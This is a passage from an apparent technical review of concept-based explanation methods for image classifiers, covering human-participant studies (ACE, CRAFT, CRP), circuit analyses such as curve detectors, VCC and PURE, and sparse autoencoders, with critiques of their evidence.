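ConceptSMILE (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) audits the output for each concept separately, because an average over concepts can hide large differences between them. It disturbs regions of an image many times and records how much the score for a concept such as "blood vessels" changes. It then trains a simple substitute model to predict these changes from which regions were disturbed, giving more weight to versions closer to the original image. The substitute model shows which regions the concept score depends on, and the audit compares these regions with where the concept actually is and with what happens when the image changes.

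Mollapour and colleagues compared two sources of concepts for photographs of the retina: MedSAM, a segmentation model for medical images, and a vision-language model that describes the image in terms of concepts. MedSAM located the concepts more accurately, and the substitute model for it explained 85% of the variance in its responses. But the vision-language model was more faithful for blood vessels and more stable under some kinds of image artefact.

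The 85% figure measures how well the substitute model imitates the concept scores, not how often those scores are correct. The audit changes the image and measures the concept score, whereas a deletion test changes the concept and measures the prediction. The audit could therefore show that a tool detects aneurysms reliably, but not that a retinopathy model's grade depends on them. Still, most deletion tests would also be better if they reported results by concept, because a tool that is accurate for blood vessels and poor for aneurysms can have a respectable average but fail on the concept that decides the grade.

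## Studies with human participants

Deletion tests don't involve people, but an explanation is of little use if nobody understands it. Studies with human participants have measured three different things:

- Coherence: whether the examples of a concept look alike to people.
- Naming: whether different people describe a concept in the same way.
- Usefulness: whether an explanation helps people predict the model's output or identify the features it relies on.

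Participants can judge from the pictures alone whether a concept is coherent and what to call it. Only tests of usefulness compare participants' answers with what the model does.

### Do the examples look alike?

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's concepts with an odd-one-out task. About 30 participants looked at six images per question and had to find the one that was conceptually different from the rest. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts. Participants answered 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the others correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

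Both scores are so close to 100% that the test can't show which concepts are more coherent. ACE keeps only the most typical segments in each cluster, so its examples should look alike even when the prediction doesn't depend on them, as with the asphalt under the police vans.

In CRAFT's version of the task, all five crops came from the same class and the odd one belonged to a different concept, so guessing would give 20%. Fel and colleagues used it to test whether splitting a concept in an earlier layer makes it easier to understand:

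| | 36 machine learning experts | 37 laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for concepts | 70% | 61% |
| Correct for sub-concepts | 75% | 67% |
| p-value of the difference | 0.18 | 0.043 |

Only the laypeople's improvement is statistically significant, but the two groups improved by nearly the same amount. This is weak evidence that splitting helps, and no evidence that it helps laypeople more. The scores also can't be compared with ACE's, because crops from one class are harder to tell apart.

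In a second task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose the group it fitted better. About 75% of the choices in both audiences favoured the sub-concept. Almost any sensible subdivision would probably produce a similar result, because a brown dog fits better among brown dogs than among dogs of all colours, even if no network sorted them.

Another weakness of multiple-choice tasks is that participants can score above chance without seeing what activates a unit strongly, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed with a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. In a common task, participants see images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then decide which of two new images also activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle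 of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could still rule out an answer by working out what the unit does not respond to.

This can change how models compare. An earlier study rated the ResNet-50 as easier to interpret than the transformer, with 83% correct against 80%, but the transformer comes out ahead when measured from these two baselines. The odd-one-out task allows a similar shortcut, since anyone can spot one blue picture among five green ones without knowing what the concept is.

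Researchers still use such tasks. In a study for *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people found the odd image out, matched a new image to a concept, and named concepts. For ConEx, Elisha and colleagues asked 58 people to match a highlighted part of an image to one of five concepts from the same class. In a survey for *FaCT* (2025), people judged how interpretable concepts were, some with heatmaps and some without. No participant saw the same concept both ways, so the survey can separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the pictures. But it had only 38 complete responses for 460 questions in ten groups, or about four people per question.

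### Do people give a concept the same name?

Ghorbani and colleagues also showed 30 people four segments of an ACE concept next to four random segments of the same class. Participants picked the ACE segments as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words.

The second figure overstates the agreement. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These names imply different behavior, since a network that detects people should respond to someone seen from behind, while one that detects faces should not. Even complete agreement would only show what the pictures have in common. If every example shows a fire engine, everyone may write "fire engine" even though the network responds to red.

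*Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports a larger test of naming, with 377 participants and six vision transformers. Two of the models learned from labelled images, and the other four are foundation models, trained on large amounts of data for general use. Colin and colleagues extracted features from each model with a sparse autoencoder and trained a simple classifier on top of it. For each of 559 images, they selected the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction.

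Participants studied nine photographs that activated a feature strongly, heatmaps showing where it was active, and a synthesised image. In one experiment, they clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. Agreement between participants is the average similarity of their descriptions, as computed by a language model.

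| Model | Score for locating the feature (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions (maximum 1) | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below the supervised model of the same size, ViT-B. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features and agreed least on how to describe them. A user's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have understood a concept.

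The study tested only features with a large contribution to a prediction, so it also shows that important features can be hard to name. If a tool dropped every concept that people can't name, its explanations would look better but could leave out much of what the model uses. Some of these features may also be poor concept vectors, because sparse autoencoders can return different vectors from one training run to the next.

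Colin and colleagues found no correlation between how interpretable a model's features were and how well the model performed on other tasks. However, they compared only six models, so they could have detected only a very strong correlation.

### Do explanations help people predict the model?

Kim and colleagues ran an early test of whether saliency maps are useful, using two types of map. In each task, workers saw four pictures with their maps, then rated the importance of the image and the caption on ten-point scales. The maps conveyed the more important feature only 52% of the time. Whenever one type led people to the right answer, the other did not, so a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which to believe.

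Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed a benchmark that has since become a standard test. It works as follows:

1. A participant sees five images with the model's prediction for each. Depending on the group, an explanation accompanies them or not.
2. The participant then predicts the model's output for seven new images, without any explanations.
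3. The participant repeats both steps twice with new images.

The utility score compares the two groups:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who saw explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people who did not}}$$

A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. Hiding them during the test matters because an explanation can reveal the model's prediction. For example, a heatmap that was red for "wolf" and blue for "husky" would let people answer perfectly without learning anything about how the model works. A control group saw heatmaps that mark visually striking areas regardless of the model. Its scores were between 0.94 and 1.02, so an extra picture alone made little difference.

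The benchmark has three tasks, each with about 30 people per group. The first uses a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second uses leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. The third uses kit foxes and red foxes, with a network that was wrong on half of the images shown.

Fel and colleagues later ran the same tasks with CRAFT and ACE. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds, with the utility score in brackets:

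| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% (1) | 75.2% (1) | 59.9% (1) |
| Best saliency method for the task | 82.5% (1.34) | 85.0% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| ACE | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| CRAFT | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

CRAFT's result for huskies and wolves is the best evidence that a concept tool can help people understand a model. People who had studied CRAFT's explanations predicted nearly every output of a classifier that often misidentified the animal. On the leaf task, CRAFT's lead of 1.1 percentage points is negligible, equal to about a quarter of a question on each person's 21-question test.

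The figures for the saliency methods and the no-explanation condition are identical to those in the 2021 paper, so the CRAFT and ACE participants were apparently recruited later rather than randomly assigned alongside the others. A difference between the groups could easily explain the result for the leaves, but is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap on the first task. All four people who designed the benchmark are also authors of the CRAFT paper, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

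The fox results weaken the main argument for concept tools. In the 2021 study, saliency maps helped least when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The researchers suggested that people in such cases need to know what the model detects in a region as well as which region it uses. CRAFT is meant to provide this, yet people did worse on the foxes with it than with no explanation. Since the network was wrong on half of the images, someone who always named the right species would score 50%, which is close to what people achieved with CRAFT and ACE.

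The 2021 study also compared utility with deletion scores. Saliency methods that did well in deletion tests were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less. An explanation can describe the model accurately and still be too complicated to learn from, so deletion tests are still worthwhile, but neither kind of test can replace the other.

A high utility score doesn't prove that the model uses the concepts in the explanation. Suppose the wolf classifier relies on snow, and every snowy photograph also contains bare trees. An explanation based wrongly on the trees would let people predict the model's output just as well. Only a photograph with snow and no bare trees, or the reverse, would reveal the mistake. Studies that use the same design, such as the one in *VisionLogic* (2025), can't rule this out unless their test images show such features separately.

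### Do explanations help people find a bias?

Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP with two VGG-16 models, one trained to rely on a thick black border around the image and one trained not to. Online workers judged from explanations whether the border had affected a prediction. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw explanations from a different method.

| Method | Border used, and people said so | Border not used, and people said so |
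|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated Gradients | 54% | 50% |

CRP's advantage over each of the other methods was statistically significant. The CRP group also saw reference images for the channels, and the study doesn't separate the benefit of these images from that of the conditional heatmaps. Participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods, even though they did best with it. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident and did worst, as with DINOv2's features.

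The question mentioned the border, so the participants knew what to look for. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the result. The study therefore supports using CRP to check a suspicion, but doesn't show that people would notice a border without being told about it.

The false alarms would also matter in practice. Suppose a user checks 100 models, 10 of which rely on the border. At the rates in the table, a user with CRP would flag about 9 of these 10, but also about 25 of the other 90. Most of the flagged models would not rely on the border, so the user would still have to test them by removing the border.

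Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, gave 240 people a more open task. Their images show two abstract animals built from blocks, which differ in the position of one pair of legs. The animals' colour and the shape of the blocks also carried a bias that was hard to see, while the background did not. To find out what the trained network relied on, the researchers changed one attribute at a time:

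| Attribute | Predictions that flipped | Share of the variance in logit changes that a linear fit explains |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Colour of the animal | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 |

Changing the background flipped almost as many predictions as changing the blocks, but in no consistent direction. So even in a fully controlled dataset, the attributes a network uses are not sharply separated from those it doesn't.

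Each participant saw either automatically extracted concepts, images altered to change the model's prediction, or a plain grid of 50 images sorted by their logits, with no explanation. They then rated each attribute as relevant or irrelevant. Participants who saw the grid did better than those who saw concepts and about as well as those who saw altered images.

This result is serious because anyone can make such a grid in a few minutes. But the concepts were not a strong example of concept-based explanation. The network's activations included negative values, so the researchers used a matrix factorisation without CRAFT's non-negativity constraint. The five concepts they showed had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34 with the logit. The position of the legs relative to the body is also hard to convey by highlighting regions. The study shows that concepts can be worse than no explanation, but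 it doesn't show that CRAFT's concepts would be.

A grid of images sorted by certainty may also be a better baseline for other studies. In the CRAFT experiment, participants without explanations saw only 15 images with predictions, in no particular order of certainty. With a sorted grid of 50, they might have learned that snow mattered, and the comparison would have been a harder test for CRAFT.

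Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues object to odd-one-out and matching tasks because these test whether people can understand the explanation, not what they learn about the model. They also found problems with asking people whether they would trust a model, because participants in their pilot studies considered a model ready for use even when they knew it was biased.

### How many concepts can people handle?

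An explanation can list dozens of concepts, each with its own weight. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how well 125 people coped with explanations that listed 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants marked which concepts appeared in a photograph, and the software added up their weights for each of four possible classes. The class with the highest total counted as the participant's prediction of the model's output. Another group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

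| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts that people recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | | 60.0% |

The study used only photographs for which the correct concept labels lead to the model's actual output, so someone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The shortfall comes from people's mistakes in recognising concepts. The lead over example images is small and could easily be due to chance, given roughly 30 people per group and large differences between individuals.

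When asked to choose between simpler and more accurate explanations, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32. Since recognition fell sharply between 8 and 16 concepts, 32 is closer to the most people will accept than to an ideal number. CRAFT's 25 concepts are within this limit, but its users look at crops and heatmaps instead of checking concepts off a list, so the results may not apply exactly.

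In the same paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much the choice of concept images can change an explanation. They explained a scene classifier twice, using labelled concepts from two photograph collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and trained CAVs for 32 concepts in each. Most CAVs detected their concepts well within their own collection, but the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was below 0.1, and the similarity for "rock" was slightly negative.

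They also found that many concepts were harder for a simple classifier to learn than the scenes they were supposed to explain. "Bathroom", for instance, was easier to recognise than "toilet", "shower" or "bathtub". This casts doubt on the idea that the network first detects the bathtub and then uses it to classify the scene as a bathroom. It doesn't disprove the idea, because a network may use a cue for bathtubs that is too unreliable to detect them on its own.

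One method predicts the model's output from weighted concepts. Its top concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with the ADE20k dataset, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. A user study could easily find the method helpful with ADE20k and could find it useless with Pascal, even though the model and the method are the same.

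## From concepts to circuits

The labelled concepts from ADE20k and Pascal gave different explanations of the same scene classifier, and a user study can't settle which is right. That requires examining how the network computes a concept and how it uses the result, which most concept tools don't address. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) divides the work of automatic tools into two phases, extracting concepts and estimating their importance, and neither covers the route from the pixels to the concept. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes finding this route as the goal of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network forms its representations as well as what they represent.

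### Four tests for a mechanism

Suppose someone claims that a network recognises cars through a channel that combines windows and wheels. The claim can be wrong in four places:

- Dependence: the "car" logit has to change when the channel changes. Deletion tests address this, provided they include controls for the damage they do.
- Construction: the channel's inputs have to include units that detect windows and wheels, and one must be able to identify these units without referring to the car channel.
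- Function: the connections have to compute what the claim implies. "Combines" suggests that windows alone are not enough, and whether that is true depends on the weights and the bias.
- Prediction: the account has to forecast the results of changes that nobody used in constructing it, such as what happens when the wheels are above the windows.

A concept vector from TCAV or CRAFT can pass the test of dependence, but this doesn't show whether it would pass the other tests. Prediction is the hardest test to pass by luck, because a name chosen after looking at example images will fit those images but may not fit a new image made to test it.

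### The curve detectors in InceptionV1

The best-studied example is a family of ten units in "3b", an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves of a particular orientation. The article *Curve Detectors* gives two reasons for choosing them: artificial curves are easy to draw, and the units are close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels.

The article distinguishes four possible meanings of "this unit detects curves". Causality means that the unit responds to curves themselves, not to something correlated with them. Generality means that it responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour or texture. Purity means that it has no meaningful second function. Family means that the units together cover all orientations.

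Many of the images that activated unit 379 most strongly showed clocks, so someone who saw only those images might have called it a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight. A unit's value before the ReLU is the sum of these products and a bias, so this step needs no choice of relevance rule. Visualizing the products showed that curves in the images were activating the unit.

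Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, also sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. His four groups were curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images, and they separated cleanly by activation. However, the unit is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted images by how much they contribute to the unit's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. The article attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. This may be right, since some of the "unrelated" images turned out to contain subtle curves, but someone who saw only the top images would expect a share much higher than 55%.

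In a stricter test with drawn curves, the best ones activated the units up to 24 standard deviations more strongly than the average image did. When the researchers drew angles and gradually rounded them into curves, the response grew. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature can still shift the activation by several standard deviations, so even these units are fragile.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how the network computes the curve detectors. The researchers read the algorithm from the weights and then used its main ideas to build an artificial network by hand. The hand-built curve units responded approximately like the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence for the researchers' account of how the detectors are built and what they do, because a network built from a mistaken account would be unlikely to behave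 like the original. The comparison uses drawn curves, so it doesn't show that the copy could handle the colours and textures of photographs. The experiments also concern what activates the detectors, so they don't show how much the logit for "clock" or "car" depends on them.

### What a composition graph leaves out

CRP's composition graphs take far less work, but each covers only one photograph, and Achtibat and colleagues note that other paths could activate the same channel.

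A graph also doesn't show what function the connections compute. Suppose a car channel receives $w$ from windows, $r$ from wheels, and $x$ from windows or wheels in the wrong places. The table gives the channel's activation for three possible functions:

| Function | Ordinary car (w = 1, r = 1, x = 0) | Wheels hidden (w = 1, r = 0, x = 0) | Heap of car parts (w = 1, r = 1, x = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
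| $\max(0, w + r)$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $\max(0, w + r - 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\max(0, w + r - 2x)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For the ordinary car, LRP's basic rule gives windows and wheels equal relevance for all three channels, so the composition graph has the same two lines of equal thickness each time. Yet the first channel responds to either part, the second responds only when both are present, and the third does not respond when the parts are jumbled. The third channel differs in having a connection from misplaced parts, but this connection carries no relevance in a normal photograph.

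Reading the weights reveals the difference immediately. By reading them, Olah and colleagues found that the car unit in InceptionV1 responds to windows above wheels. CRP users can partly determine the difference by editing the photograph and recomputing the graph. In the example, hiding the wheels would identify the second function, and adding misplaced parts would identify the third.

### The Visual Concept Connectome

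Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, combine ideas from ACE and TCAV to connect concepts across layers. Their method starts with 50 images of a class:

1. Segment the images by their activations. In the last chosen layer, the software groups positions with similar activations. It then subdivides each segment using the activations of the next lower layer, and so on.
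2. Find concepts in each layer. The software runs the segments through the network, sorts their activations into 25 clusters with k-means, and drops clusters with too few images.
3. Connect the concepts. For each pair, it computes a CAV for the earlier concept and tests whether a step along it moves the later layer's activation towards the centre of the later concept's cluster.

Segmenting an image by its activations adapts the segments to the layer being studied. In a ResNet-50, the average segment grew from 4% of the image in the first of four layers to 48% in the last. ACE's segments, which depend only on colour, stayed at about 2%.

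If $g$ is the part of the network between the two layers, $a$ the earlier activation, $v$ the CAV and $q$ the centre of the later cluster, the sensitivity is

$$S = -\nabla_a \lVert g(a) - q \rVert \cdot v$$

The connection's weight is the share of the later concept's segments for which $S$ is positive. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would favour steps away from the centre, and its pseudocode counts only values above 1 rather than above 0. Both points are worth checking when reimplementing the method.

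Using a cluster centre creates a deeper problem. Suppose the later concept is a single unit with activations of 2 and 4 in two segments, so the centre is 3. If adding wheels raises the activation in both segments, the first moves towards the centre and the second away from it. The weight is then 0.5, which is neutral in TCAV, even though wheels affect the unit. In general, if a step changes the later activation in the same way for every segment, moves towards and away from the centre balance out on average. The weight is therefore far from 0.5 only when clusters are uneven or effects differ between segments, so a real connection can have a weight near 0.5.

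The published averages are consistent with this concern. Between the layers of the ResNet-50, the average weights were 0.41, 0.55 and 0.48, while the connections from the last layer to the logit averaged 0.92. The 0.92 comes from the ordinary TCAV score, which has no cluster centre, so it doesn't show that connections are stronger at the end of the network. An average near 0.5 can also result from strong connections in both directions.

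To test the concepts themselves, Kowal and colleagues subtracted one randomly chosen concept in each of four layers while the network ran, for 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, which is evidence that the network depends on the concepts. But each concept is a cluster centre, which is an average activation and has no negative entries in a layer with ReLUs. Subtracting it also removes what most images have in common, which subtracting a random direction mostly doesn't do. Concepts from an unrelated class would have been a stricter control.

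To test the connections, the researchers compared the strength of the paths from each concept to the class with the logits that the concept's segments produce on their own. The two were positively correlated. However, the researchers summed the segments' logits instead of averaging them, so a concept can get a high total just because it has many segments.

The results are still useful as hypotheses. In a VGG-16, the graph for "tow truck" includes a concept that looks like a wheel on a road, with connections from separate concepts for wheels and asphalt. Across three networks, the number of concepts peaked at around 20, about a third of the way through the network, and fell to about two in the last layer, usually the object and its background. In another example, a ResNet-50 mistook a tricycle for a rickshaw, and Kowal and colleagues inferred from the graph that the tricycle's folding hood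 may have caused the error. Painting over the hood would be a simple way to test this.

### Granular Concept Circuits

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, connect existing channels, so they don't need cluster centres. Their method starts from the channels in which an image's activation ranks in the top 1% of the dataset, and traces each one forward through the network. It connects a channel to one in the next layer if the pair does well on two measures:

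- Sensitivity: how much the later channel's activation falls when the software sets the earlier one to zero. Any rise counts as zero.
- Overlap: the share of the earlier channel's most activating images that are also among the later channel's most activating images.

For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in a ResNet-50, including ones the researchers associated with sky, flags and a clock.

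Sensitivity improves on relevance because it comes from an intervention. But the method ignores rises, so it leaves out inhibition, which the third function in the table depends on. The overlap measure has a more serious side effect. If a wheel channel responds most to bicycles and a car channel responds most to cars, their top images don't overlap, so the method drops the connection even if the car channel depends on wheels. It favours connections along which a concept stays the same. One published circuit for a peacock starts with general blue tones and narrows to blue scales and decorative blue patterns. The circuit shows how a concept becomes more specific, but such circuits are less suited to showing how a network combines different concepts into a new one.

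Kwon and colleagues tested dependence by switching off the channels in the circuits and averaging the logits over 100 images. For comparison, they switched off equally many channels outside the circuits, or chosen at random:

| Network | Unchanged | Circuit channels off | Channels outside the circuits off | Random channels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
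| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

The circuits clearly contain channels that matter, but some of the difference between switching off their channels and switching off random ones is built in. Every circuit starts from a channel that is unusually active on the image, and switching off such a channel removes more activation than switching off a random one. The paper also concludes that the circuits are complete, but it tests this by switching off a few channels outside them, which leaves most of the network running. Showing that a circuit is enough requires keeping the circuit and disabling everything else.

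In a separate test, removing the connections with the highest sensitivity from the last block of the ResNet-50 lowered its performance, and adding them back raised it. An older gradient-based method produced slightly steeper performance curves. In a survey of 33 people, over 90% found the circuits' connections appropriate, but this measures only how plausible the connections look.

In one case, the ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Silencing a circuit whose example images looked like soccer balls raised the logit for "schipperke" the most. Amplifying another circuit, associated with black objects, also raised this logit. These are real interventions, but the researchers identified the circuits by their effect on the logit and interpreted them afterwards. A test of prediction would use the circuits' names to forecast the effect of such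 interventions on photographs that nobody had analysed.

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* comes closer to testing whether a circuit is enough, by pruning a network's connections and measuring how well the remainder can replace the original output unit. A median of 5% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score. With about 13% of the connections, however, the median score peaked at 188% of the full network's. The researchers suspect that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes some of this competition. A circuit that outperforms the network doesn't describe it accurately, so a definition of faithfulness should penalise scores that are too high as well as those that are too low.

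### Splitting a polysemantic channel

All methods that use channels as their units have trouble when a channel responds to unrelated things. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, start from the assumption that each meaning of such a channel has its own circuit. If so, one can separate the meanings by looking at the channel's inputs. For the 100 images that activate channel $k$ most, PURE computes the contribution of every unit $i$ in the previous layer,

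$$R_i = a_i \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}$$

and groups the images by these contributions with k-means. Each group becomes a "virtual" channel, and PURE assigns a new image to the group with the most similar contributions.

Suppose a channel adds the outputs of two units, one for shaggy hair and one for the walls of a maze. An image of a dog and an image of a maze may both give the channel an activation of 4, so we can't distinguish them by activation alone. The two units' contributions are $(4, 0)$ for the dog and $(0, 4)$ for the maze, which puts the images in separate groups.

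In the last layer before the logits of a ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 channels looked clearly polysemantic. One responded to both lipstick and wild boar, and another to both printed letters and orcas. The researchers compared PURE with a method that groups images by the whole layer's activations, which also reflect image content irrelevant to the channel. PURE's groups were more uniform and further apart, as measured by CLIP.

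Dreyer and colleagues discuss a flaw in this measure. One channel seemed to detect triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP put the dogs and the windmills in separate groups because they are different objects, although the channel apparently responds to the same shape in both. A score based on CLIP would therefore reward splitting a channel that has only one meaning. The basic setting also returns two groups for every channel, regardless of how many meanings it has.

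Even a correct split explains only how the network computes the channel. The next layer receives a single number from the channel, so an activation of 4 contributes the same amount whether a dog or a maze caused it, and only other channels can distinguish the two. CRP relevance that passes through a virtual "dog" channel is easier to interpret, but the network has no separate dog variable at that point. One could test the split by silencing the earlier units that contribute most to the "maze" group and checking that the channel stops responding to mazes but still responds to dogs. The paper's evaluation compares images and includes no such intervention.

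### What sparse autoencoders add

CRAFT analyses each class separately. With 25 concepts for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it returns 25,000 vectors and does not link the "fur" of one dog breed with that of another. A sparse autoencoder trained on images of all classes produces a single set of concepts. The same vector can then appear in many explanations, as a channel does, which makes it a more suitable building block for circuits than a CRAFT vector.

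The bank can also contain more concepts than the layer has channels. Suppose a layer has two channels and the concept vectors are $(1, 0)$ for stripes, $(0, 1)$ for grass and $(0.7, 0.7)$ for wheels. Both channels are polysemantic, since each responds to wheels and one other concept. The activation $(0.7, 0.7)$ could mean wheels, or 0.7 units each of stripes and grass. A sparse autoencoder that penalises using several concepts will favour wheels. This is a sensible guess if most images contain only a few of the possible concepts, but it will be wrong for an image of a zebra on a lawn, which contains both stripes and grass.

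*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1, whose curve detectors researchers already knew well. The known detectors in layer 3b don't cover every orientation. The sparse autoencoders found additional curve detectors that fill in gaps, and they split some polysemantic units into parts with a clearer meaning. The additional detectors are better evidence than a set of coherent example images, because the claim that the units form a family already implied that something should respond to the missing orientations. *Curve Detectors* gives another partial explanation for the gaps, that some units detect double curves, and both explanations can be true.

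Few layers offer such a check. Rocchi and colleagues cite a finding that even random banks can get similar interpretability scores when software does the scoring. They also point out that the concepts can change between training runs and with slight adjustments to the sparsity or the size of the bank. This instability is worse for a circuit than for a list of concepts, because every connection depends on the vectors at both ends.

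The archetypal autoencoder described earlier reduces the problem by requiring each vector to be a weighted average of real activations. Suppose a layer produces only the activations $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ reconstruct all three exactly, and so do $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The archetypal rule excludes the first pair because $(0, 1)$ has a zero in the first channel, and any weighted average of the three activations has at least 1 there.

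This makes the result more stable, but the rule may exclude the right answer. If $(0, 1)$ stands for a watermark that only appears on top of something else, the vector $(1, 1)$ will mix the watermark with its background. Agreement between training runs would then show that the rule works as intended, even though no vector represents the watermark alone.

### Summaries or variables?

One can read all this as evidence that concept vectors are summaries that the method imposes. No step of an ordinary network computes a coefficient for "stripes". The next layer takes the channel values as input, and many concept banks describe those values equally well. Researchers select one bank by choosing a constraint, such as CRAFT's rule against negative numbers. Deletion tests can't narrow the choice to a single bank. They show that the logit depends on a direction, but it will usually depend on many others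 too, including mixtures that nobody would call a concept.

The opposing view is that a summary can also be a variable in the computation. Suppose two channels both respond to stripes and the logit is $a_1 + a_2$. The activations $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ both give 4, because the logit depends only on the total. This total, the "amount of stripes", summarises the two channels and is also the quantity the network uses. If the logit were $a_1 + 3a_2$ instead, the same activations would give 6 and 10, so the total would not be enough to determine the logit.

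The curve detectors support this second view. According to *Curve Detectors*, every vision model that its researchers have studied in detail has units that detect curves, although nobody trained the models to find them. Describing these units in terms of curves remained accurate when the researchers tested them on newly drawn stimuli, and the description was good enough to build a working copy. Such variables should still be called partial, because the units are fragile and a large share of their output comes from images without an obvious curve.

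The two views make different predictions, so experiments can help decide between them for a particular concept bank. If the bank contains everything the network uses at a given layer, replacing an activation with its reconstruction from the bank should leave the logits almost unchanged. CRAFT's bank for "train" failed this check in the FACE experiment. Its concepts may still be real variables, but they can't be all the variables the network uses at that layer.

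Passing the check doesn't settle how to divide the activation into concepts. The earlier bank with stripes and grass and its alternative, with "striped animal on grass" in place of grass, reconstruct many of the same images exactly. The next layer can provide evidence for choosing between them. Let $u_1$ be the amount of stripes, and suppose that a unit in the next layer computes $\max(0, u_1 - 1)$. In the first bank, this unit depends on one concept. In the alternative, the amount of stripes is the sum of both coefficients, $c_1 + c_2$, so the unit computes $\max(0, c_1 + c_2 - 1)$ and depends on two concepts. If most later units depend on fewer concepts in the first bank, that is a reason to prefer it based on the network's connections instead of the extraction method. It isn't proof, because training doesn't require a network to have connections that people find simple.
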